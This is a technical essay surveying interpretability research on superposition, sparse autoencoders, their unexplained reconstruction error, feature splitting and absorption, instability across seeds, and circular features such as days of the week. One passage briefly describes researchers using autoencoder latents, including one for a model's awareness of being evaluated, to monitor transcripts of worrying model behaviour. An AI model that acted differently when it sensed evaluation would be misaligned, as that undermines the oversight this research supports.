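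Whether activations count as superposition can depend on which features are listed. In an example adapted from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), red and blue each have a neuron, and purple activates both. If red and blue are the only features, there are two features in two dimensions and their directions do not overlap. But if purple is also counted as a feature, there are three features in two dimensions, and the same activations are a case of superposition by Elhage and colleagues' definition.

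Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it would be hard to check for a network that is already among the largest. They also assume in their model that each feature is a single direction, though *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extends the idea to concepts with curved representations.

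The hypothesis can also explain almost any neuron after the fact. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a researcher can say the features are sparse enough to share it, and if it responds to only one, that the feature is important or common enough to have its own neuron. Neither explanation tests the hypothesis unless someone has measured sparsity and importance beforehand.

Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network could represent its features at right angles to one another but rotated relative to the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features, even though the features themselves would not overlap. Polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which they arose from noise or from a penalty that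 encouraged sparse activity.

Barez and colleagues note that sparse dictionaries can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, so finding such directions does not prove that superposition is present. Steering along a direction can show that the network represents something linearly, but not that it has more features than dimensions.

A better test would be to predict which features a network will store together and which it will drop. That would require a statistical test for superposition and estimates of how sparse and how important the features of real networks are, which Elhage and colleagues list among their open questions. In the toy model, the experimenter sets p and can check whether sharing begins near 4/7, but in a language model, nobody can measure how often a feature is active without first identifying the feature.

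## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding a language model's features, but their reconstructions never match the activations exactly. The mismatch could come from a shortcoming of the tool, or the activations could contain something other than sparse features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, gives each latent i a strength

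fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where the weights eᵢ and the bias bᵢ are learned. The ReLU keeps a latent off unless x extends far enough along eᵢ. The second half, the decoder, adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

There are usually far more latents than numbers in x. If every dᵢ has length 1, training minimizes the average over many activations of

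loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ.

Suppose a dictionary has three latents for activations with two numbers. The latents' directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same directions with biases of −4, −4 and −0.5, and c is zero. For x = (3, 4), the encoder's products are 3, 4 and 5. Adding the biases gives −1, 0 and 4.5, so only the third latent is on. The reconstruction is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), with a squared error of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. If λ is 1, the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. The first two latents would reconstruct x perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, but the loss would be 7.

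The third latent could also have rebuilt x perfectly with a strength of 5, but the loss would then have been 5, which is worse than 4.75. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate the latent's strength even when it has the right direction. Researchers call this shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided it with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k strongest latents, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

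Training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing activations accurately and sparsely, regardless of what a latent means or what the network does with the activation. Researchers hope that the dictionary with the lowest loss will also contain the features the network itself uses.

### From a one-layer model to current practice

Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained their dictionary on a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

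Many of these latents were abstract. One responded to computer code that adds numbers, including code that does so only by calling another function. When the team forced this latent on while the model processed a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3 and an explanation that the program returned a sum. But about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced that share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4.

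By 2026 sparse autoencoders were a working tool. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes researchers using them to study transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly. The researchers look for important latents, such as ones for distress or awareness of being evaluated, and then use them to monitor other transcripts. This is unwieldy because even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax.

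Dictionaries do less well when researchers already know what they are looking for. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which classifiers trained directly on the activations beat those trained on dictionary latents on average in every setting tested. These settings included scarce and mislabeled data, where one might have expected a good dictionary to help.

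### Two kinds of dark matter

Researchers borrow the term "dark matter" from astronomy for what dictionaries miss, but they use it for two different things.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used the term "dark matter" for rare features that sparse dictionaries miss. A dictionary with 13 million latents had some that represented San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer. Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, and thought that most features might be too rare for it ever to find.

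Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked for particular concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. If N latents in a dictionary ever became active, the dictionary had about a 50% chance of including a concept that appeared once in roughly every N tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion such latents to have the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

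Templeton and colleagues thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts*, OpenAI estimated that a full list for GPT-4 might take billions or even trillions of latents.

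A dictionary that lacks a latent for a concept may still capture it through a combination of other latents, though. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The model also may not have a separate feature for every coffee shop it can discuss, although Olah's count assumes it does.

The other kind of dark matter is the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Researchers usually report it as the share of variance unexplained, the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Rare features contribute to this error but may not account for all of it.

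### What the reconstruction error contains

If the error consisted only of features not yet listed, larger dictionaries should keep reducing it toward zero. Gao and colleagues found that a curve that levels off above zero fitted their results much better. They had not expected this, and suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or even noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear regression could predict a dictionary's errors from the model's activations. They ran text through two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 247,000 activations, along with the corresponding errors from publicly available dictionaries. The regressions predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself.

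This is what one would expect if the dictionary is missing many features. A missing feature is still present in the activation. If its direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, a fixed matrix can extract its contribution, which is the error caused by leaving it out of the dictionary. The regression also predicted a smaller share of the error vector as dictionaries grew, which fits with larger dictionaries having learned some of the missing features.

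But the regression didn't predict all of the dictionary's error. Engels and colleagues call the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. They assumed that this trend continues and used it to divide the total error into three parts.

| Part of the error | How to recognize it | Suggested source |
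|---|---|---|
| Absent features | It disappears as the dictionary grows | Features the dictionary has not learned |
| Linear error | A regression predicts it, but it remains in ever larger dictionaries | A dense part of the activation that no sparse sum can capture |
| Nonlinear error | The regression cannot predict it | Mistakes the autoencoder makes on features it has learned |

For one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the fitted curve as

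share unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 / n^0.317,

where n is the number of latents. By this formula, 16,000 latents leave about 31% of the variance unexplained and a million leave about 22%. No number of latents would bring it below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that Engels and colleagues measured, and in some other layers the nonlinear error did fall somewhat as dictionaries grew.

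The nonlinear part of the error seems to differ in kind from the linear part, though the measured differences are modest. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of one dictionary's error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.

The suggested sources in the table are less certain. To check them, Engels and colleagues used a dictionary's own reconstructions as artificial activations, then added known amounts of noise to imitate the dense part and the autoencoder's errors. Their method estimated both amounts well. The method failed on sums of random directions, so it works only if real features are arranged somewhat like the latents in a dictionary.

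The encoder is an obvious possible source of the nonlinear error because it has to choose latents in a single step. Inference-time optimization replaces that step with a search. It keeps the dictionary's directions fixed and, for each activation, adds latents one at a time to find a better combination. Engels and colleagues found that this lowered the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. So if the autoencoder does cause the nonlinear error, the problem is probably mostly in the directions it learned, unless the search fails in similar ways.

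A different explanation for the floor is that activations lie on curved surfaces, which straight directions can only approximate. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) compared 844 dictionaries across all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activations was a better predictor than the layer's depth alone of how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew. In artificial data with controlled geometry, the largest dictionaries had more error when curvature was greater. Only a few of the real layers had dictionaries in enough sizes to estimate a floor, and in those layers the floors followed the expected order.

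### Narrower dictionaries

If a limited number of latents is part of the problem, restricting the subject matter should help. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose dictionaries of similar size. The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the ear, where the general-purpose ones had latents for words such as "often" and "overall".

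The narrower dictionaries left less error, and what remained was less predictable from the activation. This supports Engels and colleagues' division of the error, because the narrower dictionaries mainly removed the part that seemed to consist of missing features. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. That conclusion holds only if missing features always show up as linear error. A model that answers medical questions can also do many other things, so a full account of it would need many such dictionaries and a way to combine them.

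### Running a model on its reconstructions

Researchers can measure how much the error worsens the network's performance by replacing x with x̂ at one layer and running the rest of the network. The later layers then lose any information that was in the error.

The best-known result is now a historical one. In 2024 Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. By another common measure, the same dictionary scored 98.2%. That measure compares the damage with what happens when the whole activation is set to zero:

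loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

Suppose a model's normal loss were 2, and replacing its activations with zeros raised the loss to 12. A dictionary that raised it to 2.18 would then score 98.2%. But language models improve so slowly with added computing power that a rise of 0.18 could leave the model no better than one trained with less than half the compute. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to express the rise in terms of training compute.

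It is less clear whether the error is especially harmful for its size. Engels and colleagues report that Wes Gurnee found reconstructions did more damage than random changes of the same size. The gap disappeared when later researchers used random changes that moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues' own experiments on Gemma 2 9B also suggest that the error is not especially harmful, since restoring either its linear or its nonlinear part recovered about as much of the lost performance as expected from that part's size.

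### Does missing variance count against the theory?

If the theory is right that activations are sparse sums of features, a good enough dictionary should be able to reconstruct them. Existing dictionaries leave a substantial remainder, some of it apparently permanent, and the model performs much worse without it. Researchers who trace circuits through latents have to include the remainder as unexplained "error nodes". On this argument, the theory fails because it doesn't account for all of a network's activations, and at most some of what a network represents is a sparse sum of features.

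One reply is that variance is the wrong measure, because a direction can vary a great deal and hardly affect the network's behavior. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for a direction that had no effect on the output after the first token, while a dictionary trained to preserve the network's behavior used two.

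The survey also describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on how Claude models represent concepts. They split a concept's vector into a component built from directions that affect which words the model is likely to produce, and a remainder. The first component held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but when they swapped it for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in 5%. This suggests that a dictionary could miss most of the variance and still capture most of what affects the model's answers.

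It could equally do the reverse. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous values, often nearly the same whatever the input, put almost all the variance along a single direction. Dictionaries rebuild that direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share w of the variance, then

share of the rest unexplained ≈ total share unexplained / (1 − w).

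In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance, but the 0.04% they missed was about a third of the variance outside that direction. Across their models, standard dictionaries left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before training and restoring it afterwards reduced this error by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

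Better reconstruction also doesn't reliably mean better latents. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) improved the reconstructions of an existing dictionary, but the accuracy of classifiers that used its latents only rose from 93.69% to 93.71%. *ReSAE* (2026) removed structure that a layer just passes along, which lowered the variance explained, yet the accuracy of classifiers that used a single latent rose from 78.6% to 84.0%. In principle, a dictionary could even reconstruct activations perfectly without capturing any structure. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large one could assign a separate latent to every possible activation.

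The reply is therefore a good objection to using variance as the measure, but it does not show that the remainder is harmless. Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Defenders of the theory would need to show that the lost performance has little to do with the behavior they want to explain.

Latents that are easy to describe are weak evidence that a sparse dictionary has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of a sparse autoencoder at their random starting values, then tested how well a written description predicts when a latent is active. The frozen versions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Training still helps, since frozen dictionaries did much worse in a test of control over a known circuit. Separately trained dictionaries also often contain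 different latents.

A stronger defense of the theory is that dictionaries fail for unrelated reasons. For example, training may settle on poor directions or use too few latents. Engels and colleagues found some support for this defense. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are seldom active together, a linear regression should predict its squared length, and in their experiments it did so almost perfectly.

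The theory is harder to test if its defenders can blame the dictionary for anything left unexplained. Current dictionaries do not give a complete account of a network. Networks may still be made of sparse features, but that claim needs evidence that does not depend on how well a dictionary reconstructs activations.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike a model's training data activate more latents and often leave a larger reconstruction error. A dictionary's coverage of ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to its coverage of the untested cases that a theory should predict.

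## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Asking what a dictionary has missed assumes there is a correct list for it to match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If a network has canonical features and sparse dictionaries find them, researchers should get the same latents whatever dictionary size, random seed and training text they use. A larger dictionary might add features that a smaller one had no room for, but it should not change those the smaller one found.

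Researchers usually compare two latents by the overlap between their directions, and often count 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, as a match. An overlap that high is far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two directions.

### Splitting and absorption

Latents change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set.

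Some splits are harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for tokens starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and either version could be useful. But they also found a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they call feature absorption.

Suppose a network has one feature for tokens that start with S, with direction s, and another for the token "short", with direction w. The token "short" has both features, so its activation is s + w. If s and w are perpendicular unit vectors, a dictionary with a latent for each can rebuild this activation by giving both a strength of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. The dictionary could instead give its "short" latent the combined direction (s + w)/√2 and leave the "starts with S" latent off. That one latent, with a strength of √2, rebuilds the activation equally well and lowers the penalty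 to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short".

Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary of four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, one latent learned the combined direction of the two, and another learned to fire for the more general feature except when the dependent one was present.

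They then asked Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words and studied a published dictionary for one of its early layers. One latent detected tokens starting with S fairly well but stayed off for "short", even though the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" activated instead. Its direction overlapped with "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent affected the model's choice of letter far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

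Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A latent for deception could have the same kind of exceptions, and the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal them. Absorption is evidence against the dictionary rather than against features, because the artificial data had definite features and the dictionary had room for all of them, yet training still rewarded an incorrect set of features.

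### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared dictionary sizes more systematically. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call stitching. A latent that improves the smaller dictionary's reconstructions supplies information the dictionary lacked, while one that worsens them repeats information it already had, so that information is counted twice. Latents that overlapped by less than 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve reconstructions. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

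Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller ones at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with objects that come in three colors and three shapes. Six latents, one for each color and each shape, can describe any object with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with only one active. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the nine, even if the network represents color and shape separately.

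To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, the team trained another sparse autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary about the same size as the meta-SAE.

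So the small dictionaries were incomplete, and many latents in the large ones were not atomic. The second result is less secure. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so something specific to Einstein may remain. The analysis also covers only the geometry of the dictionary, not how the network uses these directions. If later layers respond to the Einstein direction as a whole, the network could be using it as a single feature, even though it lies close to the directions for science and fame. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task or looking for a different method. Some researchers hope to avoid splitting by decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations.

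Perhaps dictionaries of different sizes describe the network at different resolutions, and can all be accurate because each narrow latent covers part of what one broader latent covers. Base64 fits this view well, since the three narrow latents together cover what the broad one did. Combinations fit it less well, because a latent for blue squares belongs under both "blue" and "square". Absorption also fits less well, because the broad latent no longer covers all of its own cases.

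### Training the same dictionary twice

Dictionaries of the same size can also learn different features, and resolution cannot explain those differences. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize their total overlap, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same pairing with an overlap of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

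Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in another dictionary responded to fragments of words. A latent that is easy to interpret therefore may not appear in a second run.

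Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94% of latents matching between dictionaries of the same size. Their dictionaries were mostly smaller and used the older ReLU design with a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK. O'Neill and colleagues' medical dictionaries showed that the choice of text also matters.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and want consistency between runs to become a standard test. They adapt a theorem about when sparsity determines a dictionary uniquely. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions from the dictionary, and no two different sums of this kind give the same activation. Then, with enough varied data, any two dictionaries that satisfy these conditions contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. This holds even if there are more features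 than dimensions.

In a test with 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, TopK dictionaries overlapped with the true features by 0.97 on average, against 0.63 for the standard design. On a language model's activations, TopK dictionaries from different runs overlapped by about 0.80 on average after the best pairing. (This is not the same as 80% of the latents recurring.)

The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible, but language models may not meet its conditions. Real dictionaries do not reconstruct activations exactly. The theorem also guarantees uniqueness for a suitable set of k × C(n, k)² activations, where n is the number of latents, k is the number active at once, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800 activations. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. The artificial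 test used only 50,000 activations, so much less data may be enough in practice, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Stable latents and stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They then checked how often each latent in one dictionary had a match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

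The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions were more likely to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones. More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but that share leveled off at around 8%.

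Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space. The main directions of that region in one run accounted for the unstable latents of another run almost as well as for its own. A flat map shows how this can happen. Any point on it can be described as some distance north plus some distance east, or as some distance northeast plus some distance southeast, and nothing about the points alone makes one pair of axes correct.

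To test this explanation, the team made artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 true features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a given latent for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Latents can therefore be unstable even when there are true features to find.

This gives researchers something reproducible to study, and Hu and colleagues cite it as a case where the stable object may be something larger than a single feature. But finding a shared region is a weaker result than recovering the features themselves. In GPT-2 this region is large, with the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about three-fifths of the available dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that some latents may be unstable for other reasons.

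Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. Researchers can also combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several dictionaries, kept the ones that recurred most often, and trained briefly starting from those. The resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well.

### Dictionaries for random networks

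A method for finding what a network has learned should give a different result when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A later test by Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the dictionary instead of the network.

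For each dictionary, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It then used each description to judge which marked tokens in a text activated the latent. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Standard measures of reconstruction were also similar.

The exception was a control in which Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared. There, the descriptions scored close to chance. This suggests that the good scores come from repeated tokens in the input. A random network still turns these into related activations, so a dictionary can have a latent for "papers" or "trainers", and a description of that latent will be accurate even though the network has only passed on a pattern in its input.

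The result does not show that latents from trained networks are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. An average score hides differences between trained and random models. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some latents in trained models covered many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

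Stability across seeds distinguishes a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had convincing descriptions. So a latent that recurs across seeds is better evidence of something the network learned than a latent that is easy to describe.

### Do different networks learn the same features?

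If separately trained networks learned the same features, those features would be harder to dismiss as products of the dictionary. The universality claim in *Zoom In* is that they do. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this claim. In the strong version, all models converge on the same fundamental features. In the weak version, the best features depend on the task, data and architecture, so models that are alike in these respects learn similar ones. Researchers could use one model's list of features for any other model only if the strong version were true.

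Bricken and colleagues tested the easiest case of the weak version, using two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They paired each latent from one model with the most similar latent from the other, and the median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Gerasimov and colleagues cite later work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that found corresponding latents in language models with different architectures.

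But such comparisons are hard to interpret while dictionaries for a single network differ so much. If two dictionaries for the same layer share less than half their latents, dictionaries for two networks could differ even if the networks had identical features. Matches between dictionaries can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that matched latents across adjacent layers of Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind told them that every dictionary in the collection the study used had started from the same random seed, which probably helped the latents match.

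The experiments on random networks also suggest that two networks processing the same text may both yield latents for its common words, whether or not they have learned anything similar. A shared latent for "papers" is therefore weak evidence of universality, and a shared latent for an abstract concept would be much better evidence. The results so far give some support to the weak version of universality but do not establish the strong version.

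### Realism and instrumentalism

A realist about features holds that a network has true features, which dictionaries approximate well or badly. An instrumentalist holds that latents are useful summaries, and that there may be no fact about which of two equally useful dictionaries is correct. Paulo and Belrose favor the instrumentalist view and call a set of latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space.

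This conclusion does not necessarily follow from their results. In the artificial experiments on absorption and on features in a shared plane, the dictionaries failed to recover true features, so a realist can blame the dictionaries. But the realist then needs another way to identify the true features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that a realist who wants to recover a network's true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Claims to have found a network's true circuits need such evidence too.

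One possible criterion is to prefer the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the activations, counting both the dictionary and the record of which latents are active. This could correct some of the distortions that the sparsity penalty causes. If three colors and three shapes are all equally common and occur independently, identifying an object takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, whether one names the combination or gives the color and shape separately. But six latents take less space to list than nine, so the total description is shorter with separate colors and shapes. With ten of each, separate colors and shapes need 20 latents, while combinations need 100. Absorption would also lose its advantage if the description could include the rule that "short" always starts with S, because recording the "starts with S" feature would then add nothing to the description.

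The answer would still depend on the data, since a separate latent for blue squares might be worth including if most squares were blue. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that preferring simplicity does not always narrow the explanations to one. And the shortest description of a network's activations may not be the one the network uses. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) likewise calls it a core question how far sparsity selects for efficiency instead of faithfulness.

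A true feature has to be something the network uses, but ordinary dictionary training does not check for this. The latents that are most plausibly true features are therefore those that recur in nearly every run and whose removal harms the model's predictions. Many of the stable latents in GPT-2 may meet both conditions. For the unstable ones, the evidence supports a shared region of activation space but no particular way of dividing it into features.

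Even if many latents are real features, a network may not consist entirely of features. Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separates two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak claim, which Smith considers well supported, is that networks represent many features as directions. The strong claim is that these directions are the basic units of the network's computation, so that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into them. Finding more linear features supports the weak claim but gives much less support to the strong one, just as finding many Latin roots in English does not show that the whole vocabulary comes from Latin.

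In the discussion of the post, Smith also says that a mechanism that is difficult to express in terms of directions with specific functions would count against the strong claim. Defenders could protect the claim by adopting a vaguer definition of "feature", which Smith calls a common move, but this would make the claim harder to test.

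## Features that are not single directions

Smith proposed testing the strong claim by looking for a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions. Researchers now have several candidates. In most of them, a network stores a quantity, such as the day of the week, as a position on a curve.

### A strong and a weak form

The linear representation hypothesis also has a strong and a weak form, but the difference here concerns the shape of a feature and not how much of the network consists of features. In the strong form, every feature is a single direction, and its intensity is how far the activation extends along it:

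activation = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each f is a number and each d is a fixed direction. In the weak form, a feature may occupy several dimensions, as long as the features still add up:

activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each f is now a short list of numbers, and each matrix V maps that list into a small subspace, such as a plane, that is nearly perpendicular to the other subspaces.

In Anthropic's July 2024 research update, Chris Olah distinguished linearity from one-dimensionality, having concluded that his team's earlier definition conflated them. In his view, a representation is linear if its features combine by addition and if lengthening a feature's vector makes the feature more intense without changing its meaning. A feature with several dimensions can have both properties. For example, the days of the week could lie around a circle, with the angle giving the day and the length giving the intensity.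 Olah expected most interpretability work to adapt easily to such features. But if networks lacked the two properties, he thought researchers would be "back to the drawing board", because they would no longer know how to think about the weights.

### Circles for days and months

Any two directions define a plane, so lying in a plane is not enough to make a feature two-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues propose a stricter definition in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. For example, a feature for places might split into independent parts for latitude and longitude, and a feature for dog breeds might split into one direction per breed, with only one active at a time.

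Points spread all the way around a circle are irreducible. A point's horizontal position limits its height to at most two values, so the two coordinates are not independent, no matter how the axes are rotated. A straight line also crosses the circle in at most two places, so neither coordinate is zero for more than a few points.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is how much information the two coordinates give about each other, measured at the rotation where that amount is smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A good candidate for a feature that is not a single direction scores high on the first and low on the second.

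To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. The days of the week lay in order around a circle in one cluster, as did the months in a second and the years of the 20th century in a third. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. The team found few other examples that they could interpret, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

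A circle is useful for calendar arithmetic because it wraps around. Number the days from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6, and put day k at an angle of k × 360°/7. Friday is day 4, at about 206°. Moving forward two days means turning by 2 × 360°/7, or about 103°, which leads to 309°, the angle for Sunday. In coordinates, a turn of θ takes the point (x, y) to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ),

so Friday's point, (−0.90, −0.43), moves to Sunday's, (0.62, −0.78). Each new coordinate depends on both of the old ones, so neither is much use as a variable on its own. Four days after Friday is one full turn plus 51°, which is Tuesday, and no extra step is needed to start a new week.

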